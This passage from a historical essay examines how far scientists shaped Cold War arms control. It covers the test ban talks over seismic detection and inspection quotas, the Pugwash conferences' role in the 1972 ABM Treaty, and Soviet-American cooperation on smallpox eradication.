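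A panel under Lloyd Berkner, one of the two originators of the International Geophysical Year, thought a tenfold reduction more likely. Small chemical explosions in cavities showed that the effect was real but weaker than Latter's limit. It was also hard to exploit. In 1962, American engineers budgeted $3.2 million to prepare a cavity for an explosion of only a tenth of a kiloton, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity. Still, nobody has been able to dismiss the idea. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in 2026 the United States imitated a muffled test with chemical explosives, to get better at detecting the kind of secret testing that China is accused of conducting.

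In November 1959 the governments sent their experts back to Geneva to examine the new data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, a study based on the verbatim records, shows that the talks went badly. The Soviets argued that the American seismometer did not match the 1958 specifications, and Fisk replied that no existing instrument did. The Soviets also wanted to leave out readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, because the Earth's structure bends seismic waves away from that zone, which weakens the signals there. The Americans insisted on using every reading. For the largest explosion, the two methods gave magnitudes of 5.1 and 4.8.

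Each side then drew its own line through the points. With M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, the American line was M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviet line was M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons, giving magnitudes of about 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. The Americans therefore counted 25,000 earthquakes a year larger than a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviets counted 3,000.

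The two delegations could not agree even on a joint statement. Barth found no sign that either group was arguing in bad faith or, on the American side, that anyone had told the scientists to disagree. The data were uncertain enough to support both interpretations, and the scientists divided between them by nationality. Within the American delegation, Bethe wanted a ban and Latter did not, yet they presented the cavity theory together. They shared standards of evidence with each other but not, it seems, with the Soviet seismologists. By Haas's definition, which requires both shared standards and a shared policy, there was no epistemic community at the talks. Fedorov came closest to making this point when he asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent its end.

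Soviet scientists wrongly suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal, but they were right to challenge the American earthquake numbers. Air Force analysts had extrapolated from records of 1932 and 1936 to estimate that the Soviet Union had 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75. Better data later put the number at about 40. According to Burr and Montford, even some Air Force scientists had doubts, but the work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake. If the work had been more open, scientists might have corrected it while Eisenhower was still in office.

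### The quarrel over inspections

Diplomats found a way around the scientists' dispute fairly quickly. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below magnitude 4.75, which American experts then equated with about 20 kilotons, and to do joint research that might lower this threshold. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold and the research, provided that everyone also paused the smaller tests for a time. The leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the pause at a summit in Paris in May, but the U-2 affair wrecked the summit. The joint research also achieved little, because it involved nuclear explosions and the two sides could not agree on safeguards against using them to develop weapons.

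After that the argument narrowed to a single number, how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union.

| Date | American demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | about 20 | no figure |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 to autumn 1962 | 12 to 20, then fewer | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | 7 not accepted | none |

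Research did change the American figure. Vela, a Pentagon programme that grew out of the Berkner panel's advice, produced better earthquake counts in 1962. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, report that the estimate of unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 fell from between 60 and 100 a year to between 10 and 15. The old demand for 12 to 20 inspections would have covered all of them. But by then Washington had dropped the threshold and wanted to ban underground tests of every size, so smaller earthquakes counted again and the total rose to between 50 and 75. Because Vela was an American programme, the knowledge that narrowed the gap came from one government's research, not from cooperation.

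In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote that he would accept two or three inspections, apparently believing he was meeting an American offer. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets came away thinking he had said two to four, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) tried to clear up the misunderstanding and welcomed Khrushchev's acceptance of inspection in principle. The two governments also discussed sealed automatic seismic stations, an idea from Pugwash scientists. By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven inspections, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

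Three inspections a year might have deterred cheating nearly as well as seven. Suppose that 60 unexplained events occur in a year, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Seven visits give them about a 12 percent chance of going to the right place, and three give them 5 percent. Intelligence would improve both figures, and a series of tests would be riskier for the cheater than a single one. Even at the right site, Scoville warned, inspectors might have to drill hundreds of feet to prove anything. In 1959 American officials had said that 100 inspections a year would give a high probability of catching violations. By 1963 both sides' numbers were far removed from any technical calculation, and the aim was to make a cheater worry about being caught.

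Domestic politics kept the two sides from agreeing. Congress would probably not have approved a comprehensive ban even with a number of inspections that Moscow accepted. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". His suspicion that Washington wanted more than seismic evidence had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into a closed society.

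In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried again, proposing an inspection quota spread over several years. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report of the time, put the supposed total at 30, or slightly more than four a year. The American ambassador was to tell Khrushchev that Soviet and American scientists had recently discussed a quota too, according to a note to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. But when Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, arrived in Moscow in July with instructions to seek the widest ban he could get, Khrushchev refused any inspections. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, asked to meet his Soviet counterparts and was told that they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable.

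The negotiators turned to a draft that the Western powers had introduced in August 1962 to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They finished in ten days, and the three foreign ministers signed the PTBT, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on 5 August. Its five short articles include no provision for verification, because each government could watch for such tests by its own means.

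### Why a treaty, and why only a partial one

A partial ban had been an option since April 1959, when Eisenhower first proposed one and Khrushchev rejected it. The changes by the summer of 1963 were mostly political.

Fallout was the oldest source of pressure for a test ban and best explains what the treaty covered. The superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and scientists warned of radioactive iodine in milk. At a meeting in April 1962, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy seemed to be the only person present who thought radiation in milk was a real problem. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, von Hippel (2025) calls the PTBT an environmental treaty rather than an arms control treaty, and argues that politicians listen to scientists mainly when the public is engaged. Scientists mattered here as campaigners.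 Without needing a joint conference, the American chemist Linus Pauling stirred up opinion against testing, and Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, pleaded with Khrushchev but was ignored.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders want an agreement sooner. They mentioned disarmament in the messages that ended the crisis, and Khrushchev explicitly linked the crisis to an agreement in his December letter. The crisis explains the treaty's terms less well, since the two sides first tried again for a comprehensive ban and failed.

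China was another reason. Kennedy hoped a ban would stop or at least isolate the Chinese bomb programme, and Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty against Beijing in their quarrel. Khrushchev also welcomed Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in June 1963, and on 2 July he dropped his demand that a partial ban be accompanied by a pause in underground testing.

The Rainier test, which gave the experts their only data in 1958, had also shown weapons designers that they could keep working underground. The partial ban therefore restricted them much less than a full ban would have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that a large underground programme continued, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

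The experts made the 1958 testing halt easier and helped start the diplomatic talks on a shared technical basis. They probably did not make the 1963 treaty possible, since each side could already detect atmospheric tests on its own. Their larger effect was on the treaty's limits. After American scientists publicly doubted that underground tests were detectable, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, used the new data to argue for a ban on atmospheric tests only. Dulles turned him down in January 1959, but Eisenhower's proposal that April was close to what McCone wanted.

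Doubts about detecting tests were a real obstacle for Eisenhower, who wanted a full ban, but a convenient argument for others. The Joint Chiefs said in April 1963 that American superiority required energetic testing in all environments, an objection that better detection could not have resolved. Later events also suggest that detection was not the only obstacle. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban as well as Washington had wanted to in 1963, even though the network designed in Geneva was never built. Governments still did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996.

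### The money for seismology

The failure to agree transformed seismology. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Berkner panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government spent it. Part of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, most of them outside the United States, which recorded earthquakes as well as bombs. Its data supported plate tectonics, the theory of how pieces of the Earth's crust move, which reshaped geology in the 1960s.

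Seismologists also found a much better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An underground explosion produces weaker surface waves, the slow ripples that spread along the ground, than an earthquake with equally strong P-waves. Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere were publishing this in 1963, too late for Harriman to use. With the new network, seismologists could apply the method worldwide to events of magnitude 4.5 and above. Moscow did not let foreign seismologists place instruments near its own test site until 1986.

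## The Pugwash conferences and the ABM Treaty, 1957 to 1972

The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought scientists from the two blocs together as private individuals, unlike the 1958 Geneva meeting, which scientists attended as government delegates. The conferences have become the standard example of Track II diplomacy, and supporters credit them with at least half a dozen treaties. The best case is the ABM Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to shield their whole territories from nuclear missiles. In 1967, the Soviet prime minister had defended such shields to the American president in person, although American physicists had by then spent three years telling Soviet physicists that both countries would be safer without them.

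### Private meetings of well-connected people

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of the hydrogen bomb. Most of its eleven signatories were Nobel laureates, and Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. That same month the Canadian-American industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to host a conference at his lodge in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The organisers preferred India at first, but the Suez crisis ended that plan and they accepted Eaton's offer. Twenty-two people attended in July 1957, four of them from the Soviet Union, as Kraft and Sachse (2020) recount in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*.

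Participants met in private and spoke for themselves. A small committee chose whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation, and by 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least once. Kraft and Sachse describe the organisation as openly elitist. Pugwash hoped its members would quietly pass ideas to people they knew in government, so the committee favoured Western scientists with official connections.

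*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists some of the people who attended an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT around 1960. They included Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who became one of the main American organisers of talks with Soviet scientists; Jerome Wiesner, soon to be Kennedy's science adviser; and Henry Kissinger, who later handled the secret side of the ABM negotiations for President Nixon. During some periods the American delegates to Pugwash kept in close touch with the White House, partly to impress their foreign counterparts, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. The State Department was less keen, and in the early 1960s it forbade members of one official advisory board to pursue their own talks with Soviet scientists under the Pugwash name.

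The Soviet group had closer ties to the state. The Academy of Sciences, a state body, ran it, and nobody could travel without official approval. In the early years Moscow hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and tried to dictate what its delegates said, with mixed success. At least one regular Soviet participant worked for the KGB. Western critics therefore called Pugwash a communist front, and a US Senate subcommittee published a hostile staff analysis of it in 1961, while Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism. But state control also helped anyone hoping to influence Soviet policy, because the people Moscow trusted to go abroad were often people its leaders would listen to when they came back.

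Eaton soon became an embarrassment. He compared the FBI to the Gestapo on American television in 1958 and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The scientists stopped taking his money and then had trouble replacing it. In 1963 the American group thought it needed $50,000 a year, about $410,000 in 2019 prices, but in most years it ran on roughly half that. If Pugwash did help bring about the ABM Treaty, it did so at very low cost. The funding figures come from the historian Paul Rubinson's review of the literature, which Karnofsky (2019) summarises in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*.

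### The sealed boxes

Pugwash's claim to have contributed to the PTBT rests mainly on a 1962 proposal. The West feared that a country under suspicion would tamper with its own seismometers. In response, American and Soviet scientists at a conference in London that September suggested putting the instruments in sealed boxes, which would record ground movements on the host country's territory without foreign staff. An international body would examine the records, and the seals would show whether anyone had interfered.

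On 19 December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations in the Soviet Union's earthquake zones, in the same letter in which he accepted two or three inspections a year. Within about three months, a proposal by private scientists had become part of Khrushchev's negotiating position. Few other episodes show so clearly how Pugwash could carry scientists' ideas to governments. Kennedy was interested, but his government would accept the boxes only as a supplement to inspections, not as a substitute.

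The American argument was reasonable. A seal can show that a record is genuine, but someone still has to work out whether it shows a bomb or an earthquake. Three more stations inside the country would have recorded small events more clearly and left fewer of them unexplained. Some would still have been unexplained every year, and the two governments were already deadlocked over how many of these foreigners could investigate on site. The negotiators excluded underground tests from the treaty in July 1963, which left the boxes with nothing to monitor, and the treaty does not mention them.

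British Pugwash, the organisation's UK branch, nevertheless states in a recent brochure that the 1962 meeting and the discussions after it influenced the signing of the PTBT. The brochure dates the signing to October 1963, two months after it took place. Rubinson's review also quotes people closely involved in the negotiations who gave Pugwash credit. They may have meant that years of conversation made a deal easier to imagine, which is possible but a much vaguer contribution than the black boxes would have been. Fallout, the Cuban crisis and the quarrel with China explain the treaty well enough without it.

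### The case against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, is a rocket designed to destroy an incoming warhead before it lands. In the 1960s both superpowers were working on them. The Soviet Union had shot down a test missile in 1961 and was building a system around Moscow, and Khrushchev boasted that his rockets could hit a fly in space. Most people, including generals, thought a country was obviously safer with a defence than without one.

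Some American scientists had come to think the opposite. They started from deterrence, the idea that neither side will attack if it expects the other to retaliate with terrible force. Suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads, that a surprise attack would destroy three-quarters of the victim's, and that the prospect of 200 landing in reply is enough to deter anyone. Both sides are then safe, though uneasy, because 250 warheads would survive. Now one side builds 300 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. In a full attack, 700 warheads would still get through, but the interceptors could stop all 250 that the other side would have left after a surprise attack.

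The undefended side must now build more missiles to restore its deterrent. If only a quarter of them would survive an attack, it needs 2,000 to be sure of landing 200, so 300 interceptors on one side have led to 1,000 extra warheads on the other. Both sides also have a new reason to shoot first in a crisis. The defended side might hope to escape almost unharmed by striking first, and the undefended side, knowing this, would be tempted to fire before it lost its missiles. Decoys add to the defender's disadvantage because they cost far less than the interceptors they use up.

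The first part of the argument, that defences speed up the arms race, is easier to accept. The second, that defences reward the side that strikes first, is convincing only to people who think the purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter. Soviet military planning in the early 1960s stressed pre-emption, which meant trying to strike first if war seemed certain. An officer with such a plan has no reason to worry about rewarding a first strike. As Evangelista and colleagues point out, Soviet participants in Pugwash did not at first accept deterrence either, and the Americans had to work hard to persuade them.

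### From Udaipur to Moscow

The Americans put their case at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Jack Ruina, who had until recently run the Pentagon agency responsible for research on missile defence, presented a paper on the subject with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. The head of the Soviet group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, disagreed and argued that the Soviet Union should have missile defences. The Soviet general Nikolai Talensky made a similar case in a Moscow journal later that year.

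Millionshchikov then changed his mind. British Pugwash reports that, by his own later account, he did so privately at a Pugwash meeting in 1964. Two Americans who knew him before and after the change attributed it to informal talks with American scientists between the conferences. This small difference suggests that the conferences were mainly useful for introducing people who could then talk at length elsewhere. The most important forum for such talks was the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, which Doty chaired on the American side. The physicist Richard Garwin recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that it met in the headquarters of the Soviet Academy, among other places.

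Millionshchikov was well placed to carry the message to his government. He was a vice-president of the Academy and, from 1967, chairman of the Russian republic's parliament, a largely ceremonial post that nonetheless showed his standing. Lev Artsimovich, who directed Soviet fusion research, was also well placed, and in *Arms Control Physics* von Hippel credits both men with helping to persuade their government. Mstislav Keldysh, the Academy's president, supported them. The leadership respected him greatly, and he argued for a deterrent strategy at a high-level meeting about Soviet missiles.

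Soviet policy had still not changed in June 1967, when President Johnson met the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. At lunch, Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that both countries should limit their missile defences, for much the same reasons that Ruina had given in Udaipur. Kosygin was indignant. He thought weapons that protected people were moral and weapons that killed them were not, and he could not see why anyone would want to limit the defensive ones first.

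Three years after Millionshchikov's conversion, the second most powerful man in the Soviet government had either not heard the scientists' argument or not accepted it, which is odd if scientists were the decisive influence. Most likely, they had not pressed it very hard. Millionshchikov did not oppose missile defence in public until a Pugwash conference at Sochi in October 1969.

Events moved faster after Glassboro. At the Pugwash conference in Ronneby, Sweden, in September 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limits and a Soviet military man spoke against them. Their disagreement caught the attention of leaders in Moscow, who were not used to seeing their delegates argue in front of foreigners. Soviet officials attended the December meeting of Doty's group. On 27 June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on offensive and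 defensive missiles. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) by more than a year. When the talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the Soviet delegates showed at once that they wanted to limit defences, which surprised some of the Americans.

The bargaining that followed had little to do with scientists' theories. In 1970 the United States offered to let each side defend only its capital, and the Soviet Union, which already had its Moscow system, agreed. The Americans then withdrew the offer, because they were building their own interceptors around missile fields in the Midwest and Congress did not want to pay to defend Washington. The eventual compromise let each country defend its capital and one missile field. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, along with an interim agreement on offensive missiles,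 at a summit that also produced other accords.

Each site could have up to 100 interceptors. The treaty also banned the development of defences based at sea, in the air or in space. Each side would monitor the other with its own satellites and radars, without on-site inspection. In the preamble, both governments stated that limits on missile defence would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The scientists had made this argument in 1964, but American officials had also been making it for years and could have supplied the wording themselves.

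### Other reasons to sign

The Soviet government also had motives for limiting missile defenses that were unrelated to Pugwash. Interceptors were expensive, an opponent could offset them for less money, and the economy Kosygin ran already carried a very large military budget. Evangelista lists cost among the other factors that encouraged restraint, along with parity, the rough equality in missile numbers that the Soviet Union reached at the end of the 1960s. Before then, Moscow would have had to negotiate with fewer missiles than the United States.

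Another Soviet motive was disappointment with the technology. The Moscow system was designed to stop a small number of missiles with one warhead each. By the late 1960s the United States was testing missiles that released several warheads at different targets, and the Soviet authorities had halved the planned number of launchers around the capital to 64. If Soviet leaders had concluded that their defences would never work, they would have given up almost nothing by signing a treaty to limit them, and signing would have pleased the Americans.

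American officials tended to prefer a third explanation, that the American missile defence programme led Moscow to negotiate. In September 1967, three months after Glassboro, McNamara announced a limited system, which he justified as protection against China. Nixon redesigned it in 1969 as Safeguard, which was to defend missile fields first. Many of his advisers valued it chiefly as something to give up in return for Soviet concessions. The timing fits this explanation well, since Moscow had shown no interest in limits while it alone was building a defence, and agreed to talks once the United States had a programme too. The Soviet announcement in June 1968 came only three days after a Senate vote to fund the American system. That was probably too soon for the vote to have caused it, but the programme had been public for nine months.

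The Senate came within a vote of stopping the Safeguard programme in August 1969. Nixon therefore had a strong reason to trade it away, since Congress might cancel it without the United States getting anything in return, a point that the Foreign Policy Research Institute's account of the treaty stresses. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because people who disagreed about what arms control was for could all support it. Supporters could present it as disarmament, as a way to make war less likely or as a source of advantage over the Soviet Union.

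The bargaining-chip and congressional explanations are in tension, because an ABM system that Congress was about to cancel would have given American negotiators little leverage. Both can be true if Soviet leaders gave more weight to American engineering ability than to opposition in the Senate. They had some reason to, because American technology was better and a small system might grow.

American scientists had a clear effect on the debate in Congress. Garwin and Hans Bethe, the physicist who had worked for a test ban, published a widely read article in March 1968 on how easily decoys could defeat the planned system, and other physicists testified against Safeguard the next year. Paul Nitze, who lobbied for the system and then helped to negotiate the treaty, attributed the opposition mainly to the country's general disenchantment. Either way, the scientists were addressing their own legislature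 and would have done so even if no American had ever met a Soviet physicist, so the case for Pugwash has to rest on what happened in Moscow.

### What the contacts changed in Moscow

The ABM case passes the first of the four tests, the order of events, since the contacts began in 1964 and Soviet policy changed between 1967 and 1969. The evidence from the written record of decisions is much weaker. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose book *Unarmed Forces* is the main argument for the scientists' influence, worked in the archives of the Academy, the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party. While writing the book, he told an interviewer that the archives held less than one might hope, according to the notes published as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. He could show that Soviet Pugwash members knew the leaders or people close to them, and that the leaders followed the meetings. There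 is very little direct evidence of a scientist telling a leader that missile defence was a mistake, though such advice often went unrecorded.

Whether Soviet leaders would have signed the ABM Treaty without the scientists' influence depends largely on what they believed about their own missile defence system in 1968 and 1969. If their engineers had already persuaded them that it was useless, they would have signed even if nobody had told them about the dangers of defence. If they still hoped to build a better system, they needed a reason to give it up, and good relations with Washington would hardly have been enough, so the scientists' argument becomes important. The surviving evidence doesn't settle which is right, and the two are about equally likely. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* summarises a letter that a group of Soviet scientists wrote to their American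 colleagues after President Reagan proposed a new missile defence in 1983. They recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet ones in the late 1960s that defences would be both futile and counterproductive. Soviet engineers could have discovered the futility on their own test ranges, so the American contribution was the argument that defences were counterproductive.

The argument against missile defence might have reached Moscow without Pugwash. Some Soviet specialists who never attended came to oppose missile defence by reading American journals and thinking about the problem themselves, though Evangelista thinks they were unusually independent. American officials also made the argument directly. But a Soviet leader had good reason to be suspicious when the American defence secretary advised him to stop defending his cities, as happened at the Glassboro lunch, and more reason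 to listen when one of his own academicians did. At the private meetings, American scientists could also talk for days about the Soviet Union's interests, which American journal articles seldom discussed. This is the best argument that the meetings offered something official channels could not.

Haas's theory of epistemic communities fits this case better than it fits the Geneva talks on detecting tests. By the end of the 1960s, some Soviet and American scientists agreed on why missile defence was dangerous and wanted the same policy. The argument against missile defence was American and reached Soviet scientists through Pugwash, which is why Adler, who traced the spread of these ideas, called the conferences a kind of "switchboard". There is much less evidence of the functionalist process, in which working together on anything builds trust between states. The participants came to trust one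 another, but nothing suggests that their governments did so as a result, and neither government used Pugwash to tell the other about its missile programmes.

Pugwash does worst on the fourth test, which looks for similar contact that produced no treaty. Studies usually focus on missile defence because it led to a treaty, but Pugwash discussed many other subjects. Missiles with several warheads were on the agenda in the same years, and many of the American scientists who opposed missile defence opposed them too, for a similar reason. A missile that can destroy several others gives an advantage to whoever fires first. But the United States had a lead in these missiles and the Soviet Union wanted to catch up. The agreements of 1972 did not limit them, both countries deployed them, and the number of Soviet warheads rose steeply for years afterwards. The physicists' reasoning was about as good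 in both cases, but the governments wanted these missiles more than they wanted missile defence.

The scientists may therefore have made Soviet leaders somewhat more likely to accept the ABM limits, and to do so earlier, and given them a respectable reason for a step that cost, technical problems and the American programme were already pushing them to take. Without Pugwash, the two countries would probably still have reached an agreement on missile defence in the 1970s, perhaps with looser limits. The treaty had little effect on the arms race, since neither country was about to build a nationwide shield, but it made later talks easier and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

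### Who gives Pugwash the credit

Many of the people who rate the conferences' influence highly have had a motive for doing so. The earliest example is a memorandum of 24 September 1972, found among Millionshchikov's papers and published in part by Evangelista. Addressed to the leadership of the Soviet Academy, it reviewed fifteen years of Pugwash and attributed six agreements to Pugwash proposals: the PTBT, the NPT, a 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed, the BWC, the ABM Treaty and the interim agreement on offensive missiles. According to the memorandum, the conferences mattered because participants knew the subject and could "unofficially inform those government bodies" that dealt with it.

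This Soviet document is valuable evidence because the man best placed to know wrote it only four months after the ABM Treaty. But Millionshchikov was seeking to justify continued state support, and his list is hard to take at face value because it credits Pugwash with almost every arms control agreement of the period. It includes the PTBT, where Pugwash's most concrete proposal came to nothing, which should lower confidence in the rest. His more modest claim, about informing government bodies, is the most believable because he was describing what he and his colleagues did, and his superiors could have checked it.

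British Pugwash's own list omits the seabed but includes the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and its brochure ends with an invitation to join. The early histories also came from insiders, mainly Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organisation from its first years until 1973. The Soviet scientists who wrote in 1983 wanted American help against Reagan's programme, so it suited them to recall how well the two sides had once agreed. Officials who say that Safeguard won the treaty also have a stake in their account, because they are defending money they spent. In the 1980s that account also helped anyone who wanted Congress to pay for another bargaining chip.

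Academic historians have been more reserved. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, distinguish between influencing policy directly and influencing the climate of opinion in which governments make it. They think Pugwash arguably did the second and may have done the first. Kraft's *From Dissent to Diplomacy*, a history of the conferences in the 1960s, concentrates on how participants learned to mix technical and political talk and so became useful for informal dialogue between the blocs. Historians can document this from the organisation's own papers, but evidence of its effect on a treaty, if it exists, would be in government papers. Even Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, a book that takes the organisation seriously, refer to its "modest impact on world politics".

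The most favourable recent judgement of Pugwash came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation interested in preventing global catastrophes. It had paid for Rubinson's (2019) survey of the historical writing as part of a project on what philanthropy has achieved. *Pugwash literature review* noted that private meetings, a complicated structure and the lack of a central archive make the group's influence hard to establish. Historians nevertheless associated Pugwash especially with the PTBT and the ABM Treaty, and Rubinson cited negotiators who did the same. Karnofsky, writing for the foundation, found in the review a "fairly strong case" that the conferences had pushed international politics towards cooperation, but added that he had not examined a detailed case for their impact. He also doubted that donors would find such an inexpensive opportunity again, since it is hard to imagine leading scientists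 today struggling to raise $500,000 a year for meetings of this importance.

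## Smallpox eradication and the Biological Weapons Convention, 1958 to 1980

Unlike the Pugwash scientists, the American and Soviet doctors who worked together against smallpox did not meet to discuss weapons. Their campaign is therefore a fair test of the functionalist claim that practical cooperation on almost any subject will spread into politics. They wiped out smallpox, the only human infection ever eradicated. During the campaign, the two governments also negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The Soviet Union violated the treaty until the country dissolved in 1991, and smallpox was one of the weapons it made.

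### A Soviet proposal

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught its most common form, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. By the 1950s vaccination had nearly ended it in Europe and North America, but it was still common in South Asia, Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. In 1953 the outgoing head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed a five-year programme to eradicate it. Most delegates objected that smallpox was a regional problem and that failure would damage the organisation, according to Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars*. The Soviet Union and its allies had no say because they had walked out of the WHO several years earlier.

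The Soviet Union returned to the WHO under Khrushchev. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a deputy minister of health, came to Minneapolis with the first Soviet delegation to attend the WHO's annual assembly and called for a worldwide campaign against smallpox. The historian Manela describes a well-judged speech in *A Pox on Your Narrative*. Zhdanov began with a letter in which Thomas Jefferson had told Edward Jenner, the discoverer of vaccination, that future nations would know smallpox only from history. He then argued that one campaign would be cheaper than vaccinating forever, since every country free of smallpox had to keep vaccinating as long as the disease survived anywhere. The Soviet Union had eliminated its own smallpox by 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Zhdanov thought ten years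 would be enough, and he promised 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that could withstand tropical heat.

The Soviet government also wanted influence. The WHO's main project was a campaign to eradicate malaria, which the United States paid for and in which the Soviets had no role. A smallpox campaign would be a Soviet initiative using Soviet vaccine. American delegates understood this and did not speak in favour of the smallpox campaign. In Washington's view, the Soviets could join the malaria programme if they wanted to cooperate.

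The assembly adopted smallpox eradication as a goal in 1959 but gave it hardly any money. For several years the programme had a budget of $100,000 to $200,000, one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff for all the affected countries. Soviet delegates complained about this at every assembly.

### Why Washington joined

Malaria eradication depended on killing mosquitoes with DDT, and by the early 1960s mosquitoes in many places had become resistant to it. American public health experts began to think smallpox was the better target. It had no animal host, almost everyone who caught it had visible symptoms, and the vaccine was old and reliable.

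The experts got the political opening they needed in 1965. The Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, and the United Nations had declared an International Cooperation Year. President Johnson's advisers wanted something cheap and uncontroversial to offer. On 18 May Johnson announced that the United States would work with other countries to end smallpox by 1975. At home, officials defended such programmes in different terms. One said that disease and poverty were the best breeding ground for communism, and that he was speaking "only of hard-headed self-interest".

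Support was grudging at first. Marcolino Candau, the WHO's director general, feared that a second failed eradication campaign would ruin the organisation. In 1966 he asked for $2.4 million for smallpox, which would raise the WHO's whole budget by 16 percent, and he probably expected the rich countries to refuse. The Americans tried to cap the budget, but developing countries outvoted them, and it passed by the narrowest margin in the WHO's history. According to the Science History Institute, the American delegates had instructions to support money for smallpox without openly supporting eradication, because the State Department did not want to seem to be cooperating with the Soviets. The department also wanted the disease gone. An infected boy from Brazil had recently travelled through New York, and Washington had traced and vaccinated the contacts of a Ghanaian woman who turned out not to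 have smallpox.

### Doses, dollars and people

The intensified campaign began in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. It used roughly two billion doses of vaccine, of which the Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion. The United States gave about 190 million, mostly in West and Central Africa.

The money came mainly from the West. Manela puts the programme's cost at $98 million. About a third came from the budgets of the WHO and other international bodies, to which the United States was the largest donor, and the United States gave another $25 million directly. *Works in Progress* estimates the total at just under $2 billion in today's dollars, presumably because it also counts what the affected countries spent. The United States supplied more than 100 technical staff and the programme's director, Donald Henderson, whose salary the American government paid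 throughout his eleven years in Geneva. The Soviet government had wanted a Russian director, and it later pressed Henderson to hire more Soviet nationals, so he went to Moscow to help vet the candidates. People from 73 countries took part, but some 150,000 local health workers did most of the work.

Soviet and American work on smallpox eradication mostly ran in parallel. The Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion of its vaccine doses directly to the countries that needed them, and less than a fifth of its doses passed through the WHO's fund. The American effort in Africa likewise began as a national programme, run by the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency. Both governments supported the same campaign, but Soviet officials shipping vaccine to India seldom needed to deal with Americans.

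The two countries' joint work was a small but important part of the program. The CDC's laboratory in Atlanta and the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow shared the advanced analysis of specimens from the field. Experts from both countries helped write a manual on making and testing the vaccine. When some Soviet batches proved ineffective, Henderson settled the matter privately and told his staff never to discuss such problems in public. He met both delegations before each assembly, and he relied on American and Soviet diplomats to press governments that were slow to act. His main Soviet contact, Dmitry Venediktov, told him early on that Soviet officials had looked into him and found him honest. Henderson recalled only one political quarrel, over a Soviet official's demand to remove a quotation from the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn from the final report. Manela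 found that the documents showed a more fragile relationship than Henderson remembered.

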